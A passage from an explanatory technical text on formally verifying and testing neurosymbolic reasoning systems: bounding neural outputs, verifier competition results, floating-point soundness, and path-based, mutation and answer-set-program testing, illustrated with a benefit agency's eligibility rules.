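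The agency could use such a method to find out whether its inference engine guarantees the order in which it applies rules. The NASA prototype relied on that order without a guarantee. The method would produce an organised record of evidence for a person to review. A proof about r1 to r5 could use the answer about rule order only as an assumption.

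## Bounding the neural parts of a reasoning system

A proof about the agency's rules assumes that the facts are true. Suppose a neural network reads scanned letters and decides which ones clear a claimant. If it misclassifies a reminder as a clearance, this false fact leads the agency to pay Dan under r3 when nobody has cleared him, even though every inference step is correct.

Training can cause such errors. Suppose a developer trains a network to recognise carers and emergencies in case files, using only the final payment decisions as feedback. If nobody in the training data is under review, r1 to r5 treat carers and emergencies alike, so a network that swaps the two labels still gets every decision right. Once reviews begin, the agency would pay suspended carers and refuse suspended people with an emergency. Researchers call this a reasoning shortcut. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning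 Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) uses answer set programming to check, before deployment, whether the rules allow only one meaning for each concept a network learns.

Even a network that has learned the right concepts can change its answer when a scan is slightly darker or noisier. To rule this out, a verifier bounds the network's output over a whole region of inputs, such as all scans that differ from a given scan by at most ε at each pixel. It then has to prove the conclusion for every output within those bounds.

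### Intervals through a layer

A neural network consists of layers of neurons. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant and usually applies a simple nonlinear function. A common choice is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero: ReLU(x) = max(0, x).

Intervals pass through both operations easily. To get the lower bound of a weighted sum, take the lower end of each input with a positive weight and the upper end of each input with a negative weight. The upper bound uses the opposite ends. ReLU never decreases, so it is enough to apply it to the two ends:

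ReLU([l, u]) = [max(0, l), max(0, u)]

If x₁ and x₂ both lie between 0 and 1, the sum 2x₁ − x₂ + 0.5 lies between −0.5 and 2.5, and ReLU turns this into [0, 2.5].

Repeating the calculation for every layer, a method called interval bound propagation, gives bounds on the scores from which a classifier picks its label. A label is certain if the lower bound of its score is above the upper bounds of all the others. *A Scalable Approach to Probabilistic Neuro-Symbolic Verification* (Manginas, Manginas and colleagues, 2025) uses interval bound propagation because finding the exact minimum difference between the scores is NP-hard.

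Networks typically have no loops, as Singh, Laurel and colleagues (2025) point out in *Safety and Trust in Artificial Intelligence with Abstract Interpretation*, so the analysis usually does not need widening. The main difficulty is that intervals do not record how neurons depend on each other, and the resulting loss of precision grows from layer to layer.

### Recovering the relations between neurons

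The following expression is always zero, because it subtracts a value from itself:

y = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

With both inputs between 0 and 1, the difference d = x₁ − x₂ lies in [−1, 1], and ReLU(d) lies in [0, 1]. For the expression ReLU(d) − ReLU(d), interval subtraction treats the two terms as independent and gives [0, 1] − [0, 1] = [−1, 1]. A domain that tracks relations between values can record that the terms are equal and give the exact result, 0.

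In a real network, the two terms may belong to separate neurons, r₁ and r₂, which the analysis approximates one at a time. Linear-bound domains keep part of the relation between r₁ and r₂. DeepPoly, for example, gives each neuron an interval and two linear functions of earlier neurons, one below its value and one above (Gu, Singh and Singh, 2025, *Cost-Driven Synthesis of Sound Abstract Interpreters*).

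For d between −1 and 1, ReLU(d) never rises above the straight line (d + 1)/2, which joins its two end points. It also never falls below αd, for any slope α from 0 to 1. Using the upper line for r₁ and the lower line for r₂ gives

r₁ − r₂ ≤ (d + 1)/2 − αd

If α is 0 or 1, the right-hand side can reach 1, which is no better than the interval result. If α is ½, d cancels out and the bound is ½. The same argument with the neurons swapped gives a lower bound of −½. Because the bounds depend on the slope, a method called α-CROWN searches for good slopes automatically.

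Branching on the sign of d removes the remaining error. If d is at least 0, both neurons output d, and if d is at most 0, both output 0. Their difference y is 0 in both cases, which together cover all inputs.

A neuron needs no split if its input cannot change sign, but k neurons whose inputs can change sign may require up to 2ᵏ cases. Verifiers therefore use branch and bound, which splits a case only when its bounds are too loose to prove the property. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports results on 60,000 verification tasks for six image classifiers, which their developers had trained specifically to make robustness provable. The leading verifier, α,β-CROWN, still exceeded the 1,000-second limit on 2,994 of the tasks.

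### Passing the bounds to the rules

Suppose a verifier shows that the network reads a payslip as an income between 18,700 and 19,300 for every scan in the region. All these values pass the test in r1, so a resident with this payslip is certainly eligible. If the bounds are instead 19,600 and 20,300, r1 may or may not apply, and the analysis has to consider both cases from then on.

A classifier can be bounded the same way, with a set of possible labels instead of an interval. Suppose the network could label a letter about Dan as either a clearance or a reminder. Dan is then neither certainly suspended nor certainly cleared, so he belongs to pay⁺ but not to pay⁻, and the agency should refer his case to an official. If the letter is instead about Cleo, who has an emergency, she is paid under the current rules with either label, so the verifier can prove her payment without determining the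 label. When several labels are uncertain, the verifier must cover every combination that can occur.

Some systems pass probabilities to the rules instead of labels. Manginas and colleagues study a driving system in which one network estimates the probabilities of a red light and of a car in front, and another those of accelerating and braking. The rules require the vehicle to brake if there is a red light or a car in front, and to do exactly one of braking and accelerating. The probability that the outputs satisfy these rules is

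p = (1 − car)(1 − red) × accelerate + brake

Suppose the verifier has found these ranges: car 0.1 to 0.2, red 0.3 to 0.4, accelerate 0.1 to 0.4, and brake 0.6 to 0.9. Applying interval arithmetic to the formula puts p between 0.648 and 1.152. The upper bound is too high for a probability because the calculation ignores that "accelerate" and "brake" add up to 1. Including that relation puts p between 0.792 and 0.963. Both results prove that p stays above 0.5, but with wider input ranges, ignoring the relation could cause a false alarm.

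Finding exact bounds through the rules can require checking up to 2ⁿ combinations of values for n variables. The formula is linear in each variable separately, so its extremes occur when every variable is at one end of its range. Manginas and colleagues avoid this search by compiling the rules once into a circuit of additions, subtractions and multiplications. They attach the circuit to the networks and run interval bound propagation on the whole system as if it were one network.

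They measured how much precision this approximation loses on a task in which a network reads handwritten digits and the rules add them up. The table shows the share of test cases for which each method proved that the answer stays correct when pixels change by up to 0.001.

| Digits to add | Exact bounds through the rules | Approximate bounds throughout |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90.60% | 90.60% |
| 3 | 86.17% | 86.11% |
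| 4 | 81.33% | 81.21% |
| 5 | 78.31% | 76.67% |

The approximation lost little here and scaled much better than the exact method. With changes of up to 0.01 and five digits, the exact method verified nothing in 72 hours, while the approximate one completed every case. Marabou, a verifier based on SMT solving, needed 314 seconds per image for the digit network alone.

### Results for the driving system

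The driving system has two six-layer convolutional networks that take images of 240 × 320 pixels with three colour channels. Manginas and colleagues selected 3,143 frames from dashcam videos and kept a fifth of them for testing. A frame counts as verified if p stays above 0.5 for every permitted change to its pixels.

| Largest change per pixel | Frames verified | Time per frame |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 96.82% | 0.091 s |
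| 0.00005 | 92.68% | 0.092 s |
| 0.0001 | 82.64% | 0.091 s |
| 0.0005 | 6.21% | 0.092 s |
| 0.001 | 0.00% | 0.092 s |

The analysis is fast, but these changes are tiny. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as is usual, one brightness step in an 8-bit image is about 0.004, four times the largest change in the table. The method verified nothing at that largest change. The networks may well tolerate larger changes, since a failed proof can be a false alarm. Manginas and colleagues suggest tighter bounds and training that makes networks easier to verify.

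The property is also limited because it compares the two networks' outputs only with each other, not with the actual road. Suppose both networks miss a red light, so that "red" and "car" are 0 and "accelerate" is 1. The formula then gives p = 1, and the rules count as satisfied while the vehicle drives through the light. To rule this out, the verifier would also have to prove that the first network detects the red light in every image of the region. This is possible for a labelled test frame, but no labels are available on the road.

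### How far verification reaches on transformers

Most current language models are transformers. Their central operation, attention, uses the softmax function to turn scores into weights, and it multiplies together values that all depend on the input. Linear bounds on such products are often loose, for the same reason that multiplying [−4, 4] by itself produced an impossible −16.

The 2026 competition included a benchmark with two small vision transformers that classify images of 32 × 32 pixels. One has two layers and the other has three, and each has three attention heads and about 70,000 parameters. Both use an alternative to layer normalisation, a standard transformer component. Verifiers had 100 seconds per image to prove that the label stays correct when every pixel changes by up to 1/255.

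| Verifier | Images verified, out of 200 |
|---|---|
| ACT | 200 |
| α,β-CROWN | 123 |
| Vibecheck | 111 |
| PyRAT | 70 |
| NeuralSAT | 63 |
| n2v | 20 |

ACT's result should be read with caution. The benchmark's designers had removed most images for which they could find a counterexample, so a wrong "verified" verdict would probably go unnoticed, and they warn that the benchmark may not reveal unsound verifiers. ACT also gave ten incorrect results on other benchmarks, and Ladner and colleagues do not explain the gap between ACT and the other verifiers. The 123 images that α,β-CROWN verified are a more reliable indication of what is possible.

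The designers had also removed the easiest images, so the scores understate how many ordinary images a verifier could handle. The number of parameters alone does not determine how hard a network is to verify. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties of a convolutional network with 138 million parameters, although some of them allowed only a single pixel to change.

The competition's text benchmark, safeNLP, used a much smaller target. A language model first turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers, called an embedding. A network with one hidden layer of 128 neurons then classifies the embedding, for instance to recognise when a user asks whether a chatbot is human. The verifier examines only this second network. For each sentence, it receives the smallest box that contains the embeddings of a set of rewordings, and it must prove that the network labels every point in the box correctly.

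The two best verifiers settled all 1,080 cases, proving 418 and finding counterexamples in 662. A counterexample can be a point that matches no actual sentence. A proof covers only rewordings whose embeddings fall inside the box, and it assumes that the language model computed those embeddings as expected.

None of the benchmarks that Ladner and colleagues describe involves a model that generates text, though they list *ZonoGPT*, a 2026 paper by Duong, Le and Nguyen on an abstract domain for large GPT models.

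### Why robustness says little about reasoning

Even a proof that a full-sized language model is robust to small changes would not show that it reasons correctly. Singh, Laurel and colleagues note that a classifier that gives every input the same label is perfectly robust. Similarly, a model that always answers "not eligible" to questions about carers is robust on those questions even when the answer is wrong.

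Correct reasoning often requires the answer to change when the wording changes slightly. "Dan is not cleared" and "Dan is now cleared" differ by one letter, but if Dan is under review, r4 suspends him only in the first case. A model that gave the same answer to both would be more robust but less accurate. Many small changes to an embedding also don't correspond to any change of wording, so a proof about them may not cover any other sentence.

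A model also generates an explanation one token, or piece of text, at a time, and each token becomes part of the input for the next. A proof that the first token is stable therefore does not cover the steps that follow. A property such as "every step follows from the rules" would be more useful, but it depends on meaning, which has no simple counterpart in the model's numerical inputs. Singh, Laurel and colleagues see this as a general obstacle to properties that go beyond the neighbourhood of particular test inputs. They also report that proofs for networks with standard training can rely on spurious features of the input, so even a provably robust network may be untrustworthy.

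Developers can instead check each answer as the model produces it. *Forethought* (2026) describes a system in which small language models make individual judgements, while ordinary code controls the order of steps and checks every output. The paper uses "verification" to mean checking outputs against stated requirements and measuring performance on data, and does not claim end-to-end formal correctness. The solver and proof checks described earlier can establish more about a particular answer if the translation into logic is correct.

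### Abstract operations written by language models

Each nonlinear function in a network needs its own abstract version, as ReLU needed its upper and lower lines. This version is usually called an "abstract transformer", a term unrelated to the transformer architecture. Designing one by hand takes expertise, and a mistake makes the verifier unsound.

Gu, Singh and Singh have language models write them for a function and an abstract domain that the user specifies.

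1. A language model proposes several candidates in ConstraintFlow, a small language for bounds on neurons.
2. A program checks their syntax and types, and a second model tries to repair any faults.
3. ProveSound, a tool based on the solver Z3, tests whether each candidate's result covers everything the function can produce, for every possible abstract input. It returns either a proof or a counterexample.
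4. If no candidate is sound, a cost function measures how far each one is from soundness. The best candidate and its counterexamples go into the next prompt.

Gu and colleagues illustrate the process with HardSigmoid, which is 0 below −3, 1 above 3, and a straight line in between. They found no generally sound DeepPoly version of it in the literature. The check is necessary because copying the method for ReLU, which uses the line between the end points as an upper bound, can fail. For inputs from −4 to 4, that line is (x + 4)/8, which gives 0.875 at x = 3, where HardSigmoid is 1. A solver can find this counterexample, and the model can use it to correct the next attempt.

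The process can still fail, since it stops after a maximum number of attempts. A sound result can also be too loose to prove much, such as one that bounds HardSigmoid's output between 0 and 1 for every input. Gu and colleagues report that their results are as precise as handmade versions for common functions, and that the method also produces precise results for functions that had no handmade version.

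Vibecheck, which placed second in the 2026 competition, was built without the proof step. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak used Claude Code to write the entire verifier in two months. It scored 2,278.6 points in the main track, against 2,344.0 for α,β-CROWN, and gave no incorrect results. More than 3,000 solved cases without an error are good evidence that the verifier is sound, but they don't prove it, whereas ProveSound's check covers every input to the abstract operation.

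### Real numbers and floating-point numbers

ProveSound's guarantee applies to a mathematical description over the real numbers, which a compiler then turns into a program. Many other network verifiers also work over the real numbers. *The RAIL Principles for Neurosymbolic AI* (2026) observes that guarantees for neural networks often rely on simplified assumptions. Exact arithmetic is one such assumption, and deployed networks never satisfy it.

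Computers store most numbers in floating-point form, with a limited number of digits, and round after each operation. In the common 32-bit format, 16,777,216 + 1 gives 16,777,216, because the format cannot represent 16,777,217. Suppose a network's score is 16,777,216 + 1 − 16,777,216. In exact arithmetic the score is 1, so a proof over the real numbers can show that it is positive. A computer that works from left to right gets 0, while one that does the subtraction first gets 1. Different processors and software libraries add numbers in different orders, so the same network can behave differently on two machines.

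Rounding errors are usually much smaller than this, but they can change an input's label when two scores are almost equal. Attackers can look for such inputs. *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025) cites a paper on this by Jia and Rinard, *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*.

This problem has also affected how the competition judges counterexamples. Earlier editions accepted inputs that broke the stated limits by a small tolerance, so one verifier could prove a property while another "refuted" it, and both answers could count as correct. Since 2026, the input must satisfy the limits exactly, and the organisers compute the output with a fixed version of a standard program, ONNX Runtime. If the output violates the property only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the verifier still gets its points, but the result cannot prove another verifier wrong. Ladner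 and colleagues acknowledge that this makes borderline cases reproducible without settling them, since ONNX Runtime also rounds.

A sound analysis must account for rounding in both the verifier and the deployed network. The verifier can keep its own rounding from making the bounds too narrow by always rounding lower bounds down and upper bounds up. To cover the network's rounding, the analysis must widen the bounds of each operation by the largest possible rounding error. If the order of operations is not fixed, the bounds must hold for every order the hardware might use.

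PyRAT's developers claim floating-point soundness for its analysis on CPUs, but not for the faster analysis on GPUs. Urban and Miné think a tool may assume real arithmetic only if it states this limitation clearly. They conclude from avionics practice that soundness for safety-critical software should include floating-point computations.

A simpler remedy is for the agency to accept the label "clearance" only if its score exceeds every other label's score by more than the largest rounding error that an analysis of the deployed network allows. The agency would treat any closer result as unknown and send the letter to an official. It would also have to repeat the error analysis after changing the network, the software library or the processor, because a new order of operations can increase the error.

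## Building a test suite around critical reasoning paths

A test can reveal errors that a proof about r1 to r5 misses, because the proof applies to a model of the agency's system, while the test runs the system itself, with its real engine, software libraries and rounding. But each test covers only one case, so the agency has to choose which cases to test. It can start from reasoning paths, the chains of rule applications that lead from input facts to a conclusion, and concentrate on those whose failure would matter most. The procedure has eight steps.

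1. Draw a graph that shows which rules supply conditions of which other rules.
2. List the paths through the graph to each conclusion.
3. Use a solver or a static analyser to remove paths that no input can follow.
4. Rank the remaining paths by the harm a failure would cause and by the warnings that static analysis left unresolved.
5. Choose inputs for each path, especially on both sides of any limit.
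6. Take the expected answers from the policy, without running the rules.
7. Run the tests and measure which rules and paths they exercised.
8. Put deliberate errors into the rules and see whether the tests notice.

### From rules to paths

In the agency's graph, arrows lead from r1 and r2 to r3, because both conclude "eligible", which r3 requires. Rule r4 also affects r3, but it blocks the payment. Rule r5 is not connected to any other rule.

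To list the paths to a payment, a tester first has to turn "not suspended" into conditions that a claimant can meet. Negating r4, as s(CASP) does when it builds dual rules, shows that a claimant is not suspended if she is not under review or an officer has cleared her. The two routes to eligibility and two ways of not being suspended combine into four paths through r3, and r5 adds a fifth. KB-Reducer's label for "pay" contains the same five cases.

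Larger rule bases need a definition of a path that a program can apply. Grossner, Preece and colleagues (1993), in *Exploring the Structure of Rule Based Systems*, start from goals. The designer first declares which combinations of conclusions count as a meaningful result. A path is then a set of rules that meets three conditions:

- Together, the rules produce every conclusion in one of these combinations.
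- If other rules can supply a condition of a rule in the path, some rule in the path does supply it. All other conditions come from the input.
- Every conclusion that a rule produces is either part of the goal or a condition of another rule in the path.

They built this definition into a program called Path Hunter and applied it to the Blackbox Expert, a rule base that solves a puzzle. The player fires beams into a closed grid and works out from their exit points where balls are hidden. Path Hunter splits a rule that contains an "if" in its action part into one rule per outcome, which turned the 442 CLIPS rules into 512 simpler ones. From these it found 516 paths, typically with five or six rules each. The designer of the rule base confirmed that the paths matched the intended reasoning.

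Path Hunter kept the number of paths manageable by treating rules with identical conditions and conclusions as one, and by linking only rules that serve the same subproblem. When a goal was so general that too many combinations of rules could reach it, the designer could replace it with several narrower goals.

Listing the paths also exposed errors before anyone ran a test. One rule belonged to no path because it took its conditions from the beam-tracing rules but produced a conclusion meant for the beam-selection rules. Elsewhere, the designer had used the same predicate with two slightly different meanings.

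Earlier definitions had other weaknesses, according to Grossner and colleagues. The dependency graph in EVA, an expert-system checker, links some rules that do not depend on each other, so it contains many paths that never occur. James Kiper's logical path graphs, published in 1992, avoid this by modelling the state of the system as each rule fires, but computing these states takes a lot of computation. *Tool for Structural Testing of Rule-based System*, a 1993 work from Miami University, noted that Kiper's algorithm still needed investigation on large rule bases.

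Path Hunter's definition doesn't suit r1 to r5 as they stand, because it covers only facts that must be present and so can't express "not suspended". Applying it by hand gives three paths to a payment (r1 with r3, r2 with r3, and r5 alone). It leaves out r4, since no rule requires anyone to be suspended. A tester who relied on these three paths would have no reason to include a claimant under review. Replacing "not suspended" with its two alternatives before listing the paths solves this.

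### Removing impossible paths and finding suspicious ones

Some listed paths may be impossible for any test to exercise. Path Hunter's definition compares predicates but not their arguments, so a rule that concludes band(X, low) would appear to supply the condition band(X, high). A tester can detect these paths by combining all the conditions along each one and using a solver to check whether they can hold together.

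This check has to over-approximate what can happen, so that it never removes a possible path, even if it keeps some impossible ones. It also depends on what the agency has declared about its inputs. If the declarations rule out negative incomes but an accounting correction produces an income of −200, the solver will have removed a path that real data can follow. The tests should therefore include a negative income and require the system to reject it.

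All five payment paths are possible. The same query can also search for faults if the tester adds the negation of a required property to each path. To test the ban on payments during a review, the tester adds "under review and not cleared". Only the emergency path is compatible with this condition, so the solver returns a test input that triggers the known r5 violation.

*Software Model Checking via Summary-Guided Search* (Fang, Kincaid and Reps, 2025) presents GPS, a tool that automates this kind of search for ordinary programs, where loops can make the number of paths unlimited.

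1. Static analysis computes a summary of all paths from the start of the program to an error. The summary is an over-approximation.
2. An SMT solver checks whether any values satisfy the summary. If none do, the error cannot occur.
3. Otherwise, the solver's values become a test input, and GPS runs the program on it.
4. If the run doesn't reach the error, GPS examines the branches that the run did not take. It discards those from which, according to the summaries, the error is out of reach, and generates new tests for the others.

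One of their examples counts up to an input N and fails if the count reaches 1,000. The summary directly gives the input N = 1,000, so GPS finds the error with a single test. An older family of methods needs 1,000 tests, each going round the loop once more than the last. Another example adds up N, N − 1 and so on down to 1, with an error if the total is 2. The summary is too coarse to rule this out, so GPS runs the program with N = 1 and gets a total of 1. It then finds that none of the three remaining branches can reach the error, which proves the program safe.

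The table shows how many programs each tool solved correctly within ten minutes per program.

| Tool | 230 competition programs | 9 safe examples | 58 programs with input-dependent errors | All 297 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPS | 214 | 9 | 57 | 280 |
| VeriAbs | 201 | 7 | 29 | 237 |
| CPAChecker | 146 | 2 | 40 | 188 |
| Symbiotic | 158 | 2 | 23 | 183 |

GPS beat VeriAbs by 43 programs, 28 of them from the group with input-dependent errors. Fang and colleagues assembled this group themselves, and it contains the kind of error GPS is best at finding. The lead is much smaller on the competition programs. Removing the summaries from one variant of GPS cut its total from 273 to 171, so they clearly help. All 297 programs are conventional, so the results don't show how well the method would work on a rule base.

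Static analysis can also show the boundaries between cases. *Abstract Interpretation Based Program Testing* (Cousot and Cousot, 2000) describes a method called abstract testing, in which the programmer states what must always hold and what must eventually happen. The analyser then alternates between working forwards from the inputs and backwards from the intended end. One example program reads a number n and computes its factorial by repeatedly multiplying by n and subtracting 1 from n until n is 0. The analysis finds that n must be at least 0 at the start, because otherwise the program must overflow or run forever. It also finds that the result is positive, which forward and backward analysis miss when each runs only once.

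Abstract testing verifies whole sets of runs, and the tester still has to choose individual inputs. For the factorial, −1 and 0 are obvious candidates. Working backwards from "pay" through r1 gives the condition that income is at most 20,000, which suggests testing 20,000 and 20,001.

### Which paths are critical

A critical reasoning path is one whose failure would cause serious harm or break a required property. This is a working definition, because the literature on testing rule bases does not seem to have a standard one. Grossner and colleagues select paths by the goals they reach, and others select tests by how much of the rule base they cover. (In project planning, "critical path" has the unrelated meaning of the longest chain of dependent tasks.)

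The required properties for the agency are that it makes no payments during an uncleared review and that it pays low-income residents who are not under review.

| Path to payment | What a failure could do | What static analysis leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| emergency | break the ban | nothing, since the violation is confirmed |
| resident on a low income, cleared | break the ban if the clearance is wrong | whether the clearance record is right |
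| carer, cleared | break the ban if the clearance is wrong | whether the clearance record is right |
| resident on a low income, not under review | break the duty to pay | whether the system reads incomes near 20,000 correctly |
| carer, not under review | refuse a carer who qualifies | whether the agency has a duty to pay carers |

The first four paths are critical because each can break one of the two properties. The emergency path comes first because it already breaks one. The two paths that rely on a clearance come next, especially if a neural network reads the clearance letters.

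No stated requirement protects carers, so the last path is critical only because of the harm an error could cause. But a carer who loses the benefit may suffer as much as anyone else, so the agency should fill this gap in the specification by adding a duty to pay carers. With only five paths, the agency can test them all and use the ranking to decide which need more tests. In a rule base with hundreds of paths, it would also use the ranking to decide which to leave untested.

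### Inputs and expected answers

The suite below covers the five paths and adds three cases in which the agency should not pay. Unless the table shows otherwise, the claimant is a non-resident with an income of 30,000 and none of the other facts apply.

| Test | Claimant | Expected | Result of r1 to r5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | resident, income 20,000 | pay | pay |
| 2 | resident, income 20,001 | no payment | no payment |
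| 3 | resident, income 18,000, under review, cleared | pay | pay |
| 4 | carer | pay | pay |
| 5 | carer, under review, cleared | pay | pay |
| 6 | carer, under review, not cleared | no payment | no payment |
| 7 | emergency | pay | pay |
| 8 | emergency, under review, not cleared | no payment | pay |

Each claimant can receive a payment by at most one path. If the claimant in test 1 were also a carer, r2 would make her eligible, and the test would pass even if r1 were broken.

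Tests 1 and 2 determine the income limit exactly if incomes are whole numbers and r1 has the form "income at most c". A limit of 2,000 fails test 1, a limit of 25,000 fails test 2, and only 20,000 passes both. Tests 1 and 2 would miss a rule that accepts only an income of 20,000, but test 3 would catch it because it uses an income of 18,000.

A tester can run the same boundary cases with scanned payslips. If test 1 passes with typed income but fails with a scan, the error is in the neural network that reads the payslip.

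The expected answers have to come from the agency's policy. If the tester had obtained them by running the rules, the expected answer for test 8 would be "pay", and the test would fail once someone fixed the violation. Such tests are useful for detecting unintended changes to a rule base, but they can't show that the original rules were right.

### Why full coverage can miss a fault

Barr (1997) points out in *Applications of Rule-Base Coverage Measures to Expert System Evaluation* that a rule-based system's score on a set of test cases applies only to the parts of the system that the cases exercised. Developers often report the score as though it applied to all of the rules. Barr represents a rule base as a graph that leads from the inputs through intermediate conclusions to final ones, and defines five measures of coverage.

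| Measure | What the tests must include |
|---|---|
| Each class | a path to every final conclusion |
| Each hypothesis | also a path to every intermediate conclusion |
| Each class, every sub-class | a path for every connected pair of intermediate and final conclusions |
| Each class, every finding | a path for every connected pair of input and final conclusion |
| All edges | a use of every link in the graph |

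Even "all edges", the strongest measure, does not require every combination of links. Barr also gives a formula for counting paths and treats the result as the maximum number of tests needed to cover all edges. Applied by hand to the payment rules, the formula gives 4. Two rules conclude "pay", the second route to eligibility adds one path, and the second way of avoiding suspension adds another. There are actually 5 combinations, because alternatives at different points multiply, whereas the formula adds them.

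Two tests can cover every rule and still miss the r5 violation. The first claimant is a low-income resident and carer who has an emergency and is not under review. If the engine applies every rule it can, r1, r2, r3 and r5 all fire for this claimant. The second claimant is a carer with an uncleared review and no emergency, which makes r4 fire. Both tests pass because the system handles both claimants correctly. They would also pass if someone deleted any one of r1, r2, r3 and r5, because the first claimant would still receive a payment through other rules.

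Testing each path separately prevents this kind of masking but still does not expose the violation. Tests 1 to 7 cover all five rules and all five paths, but the suspended claimant in test 6 has no emergency, and the claimant with an emergency in test 7 is not under review. No arrow in the graph connects r4 and r5, so graph-based measures never require a test in which both fire. Only the agency's policy connects them, so test 8 is based on that policy.

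Coverage still helps find what a suite leaves out. If no test exercises part of a rule base, either the suite is too small or that part is unnecessary, and someone who knows the subject has to decide which. Barr also uses the graph to choose which tests to repeat after a change. In a small prototype for diagnosing rheumatic diseases, 57% of the intermediate conclusions that lead to rheumatoid arthritis also lead to mixed connective tissue disease. Anyone who edits the rules for the first disease should therefore repeat the tests for the second. The overlap in the other direction is 36%.

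To measure path coverage, a tester has to match the engine's record of fired rules with the listed paths. Preece and colleagues built Path Tracer to do this for CLIPS. They call a path "pursued" if at least one of its rules has fired and "completed" if all have. The match is sometimes uncertain. For example, a rule may leave out a fact that is already in memory, so its record fits more than one of the simplified rules in Path Hunter's list.

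Path Tracer therefore offers three ways of counting the links between rules in a path. The conservative count includes only chains that Path Tracer can match with certainty from start to finish. The moderate count includes each chain up to the first uncertain match, and the liberal count includes that match too. In an example path with six links, the three methods count two, four and six links from the same record. A coverage figure is hard to interpret unless the tester reports which method produced it.

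### Putting errors into the rules on purpose

Mutation analysis measures whether a test suite detects faults rather than how much of the rule base it exercises. The tester makes many copies of the rule base, called mutants, each with one small error. The tester then runs the suite on every mutant. If all the tests pass on a mutant, the suite is probably missing a case.

The original rules should pass the suite first. Suppose the agency decides that a suspension stops every payment, so it adds "not suspended(X)" to r5. All eight tests now pass, and the suite gives the following results on seven mutants.

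| Change to the corrected rules | Tests that fail |
|---|---|
| r1: "at most 20,000" becomes "below 20,000" | 1 |
| r1: the limit becomes 2,000 | 1, 3 |
| r1: "resident" is missing | none |
| r2: the whole rule is missing | 4, 5 |
| r3: "not suspended" is missing | 6 |
| r4: "not cleared" is missing | 3, 5 |
| r5: "not suspended" is missing | 8 |

The suite has no low-income non-resident who is neither a carer nor in an emergency, so no test fails when r1 stops checking residence. A ninth test, with a non-resident on 18,000 and "no payment" as the expected answer, catches this error. Test 8 remains useful after the repair because, as the last row shows, it is the only test that would fail if a later edit brought the violation back.

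Some mutants pass every test because they behave exactly like the original. Adding r6, the redundant rule for carers on low incomes, would produce one. A tester has to identify such mutants, by hand or with a solver, and exclude them before counting the surviving mutants against the suite.

### Tests for answer set programs

An answer set program may have several answer sets, so a test has to specify in how many of them a conclusion should hold. Amendola, Berei and colleagues (2024), in *Unit Testing in ASP Revisited*, designed a language for this in which programmers write tests as comments next to the rules. Here is a test of the agency's rules in this language, including the rule that clears suspended people who win an appeal:

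```
%** @test(name = "ana_is_paid",
      scope = { "payment_rules" },
      input = "resident(ana). income(ana, 18000).
               under_review(dan). appeal_won(dan).",
      assert = {
        @trueInAll(atoms = "pay(ana)."),
        @trueInAtLeast(number = 1, atoms = "pay(ana).") }
) **%
```

The scope names the block of rules under test, and the input supplies the facts. The first assertion requires Ana's payment in every answer set, and the second requires it in at least one. Dan's appeal creates the odd loop described earlier, which leaves no answer sets. The first assertion therefore passes trivially, and the error is found only because the second fails.

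Testers often want to run a few rules in isolation. *Unit Testing in ASPIDE* (Febbraro, Leone and colleagues, 2011) describes an earlier language that bases its units on splitting sets. These divide a program so that the rules outside a unit don't influence the conclusions inside it, and the unit behaves the same way alone as in the whole program. Rule r4 can form such a unit because no other rule affects "suspended". If the agency adds the rule that clears everyone who isn't suspended, that rule and r4 depend on each other, and a tester should keep them together. The newer language allows any selection of rules, which is more flexible but makes the tester responsible for such dependencies.

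Amendola and colleagues evaluated their language with mutants of three well-known ASP programs: one that finds a route through every node of a graph, one that places restaurant depots, and one that evaluates logical formulas with two quantifiers. They combined 17 test specifications with random inputs to produce 570 tests. Each program had nine mutants, and at least one test failed on each of the 27. The 5,700 test runs on the originals and mutants took 135 seconds in total.

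They also re-created the method of the 2011 tool, which completed only 4,373 of these runs and needed 10 hours. The older method checks an assertion about all answer sets by listing them all. The new tool adds a constraint to the program so that the solver searches directly for an answer set that violates the assertion. The speed therefore comes partly from this method and partly from small inputs, which matter because checking such assertions is computationally hard in the worst case.

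Detecting 27 out of 27 mutants is encouraging, but the programs were short textbook examples, and up to 459 tests ran on a single one. The mutants also came from simple changes such as deleting a rule or renaming a predicate. Errors from misunderstanding a policy may be harder to catch, because whoever wrote the tests may share the misunderstanding.

The results agree with earlier research that Amendola and colleagues summarise. Janhunen and colleagues defined coverage measures for ASP in 2010, and a year later they compared tests based on program structure with random ones. Random testing was quite effective if it used enough valid inputs. In 2012, Oetsch and colleagues found support for the small-scope hypothesis that many errors show up on inputs with only a few objects. Rules r1 to r5 never relate two people, so one claimant per test is enough. A rule that makes people eligible through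 their partners needs at least two.

How well random testing works depends on where the inputs come from. The r5 violation occurs in 8 of the 64 combinations of facts, so 20 combinations drawn at random have a 93% chance of including at least one that triggers it. If the agency instead draws cases from its files, and only one claimant in 1,000 has both an emergency and an uncleared review, a sample of 1,000 cases still has a 37% chance of missing the violation.

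### Reasoners whose paths vary between runs

A rule engine that applies its rules in a fixed order follows the same path every time it receives the same facts, but a language model may follow different paths in different runs, so a single passed test shows little. If a model takes a faulty path in 5% of runs, a tester needs 59 independent runs of the same case to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. For a path that occurs in 1% of runs, the tester needs 299. It makes sense to concentrate these repetitions on the critical paths.

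Measuring path coverage is also harder because the model's written explanation may not match how it reached its answer. Tool calls and solver queries are more reliable evidence of the path it took. For instance, a log can show whether a chatbot looked up the clearance record before it told Iris she would receive the benefit.

Property-based testing makes it practical to run many different cases. The tester states a property that must hold for every input, and a program generates inputs and looks for one that violates it. When the correct answer to each generated case is unknown, the property can relate the answers to two similar cases. Such tests are called metamorphic. The agency's rules suggest several:

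| Change to a case | Permitted effect on the answer |
|---|---|
| give the claimant another name | none |
| list the facts in a different order | none |
| raise a carer's income from 10,000 to 60,000 | none |
| record a clearance | may turn a refusal into a payment, but not the reverse |
| put the claimant under review | may turn a payment into a refusal, but not the reverse |

The model's answers can vary even when the input stays the same, so the tester should run both versions of a case several times and compare how often each answer occurs. The suite also needs tests with fixed answers, because a chatbot that refuses everyone would pass every metamorphic test in the table.

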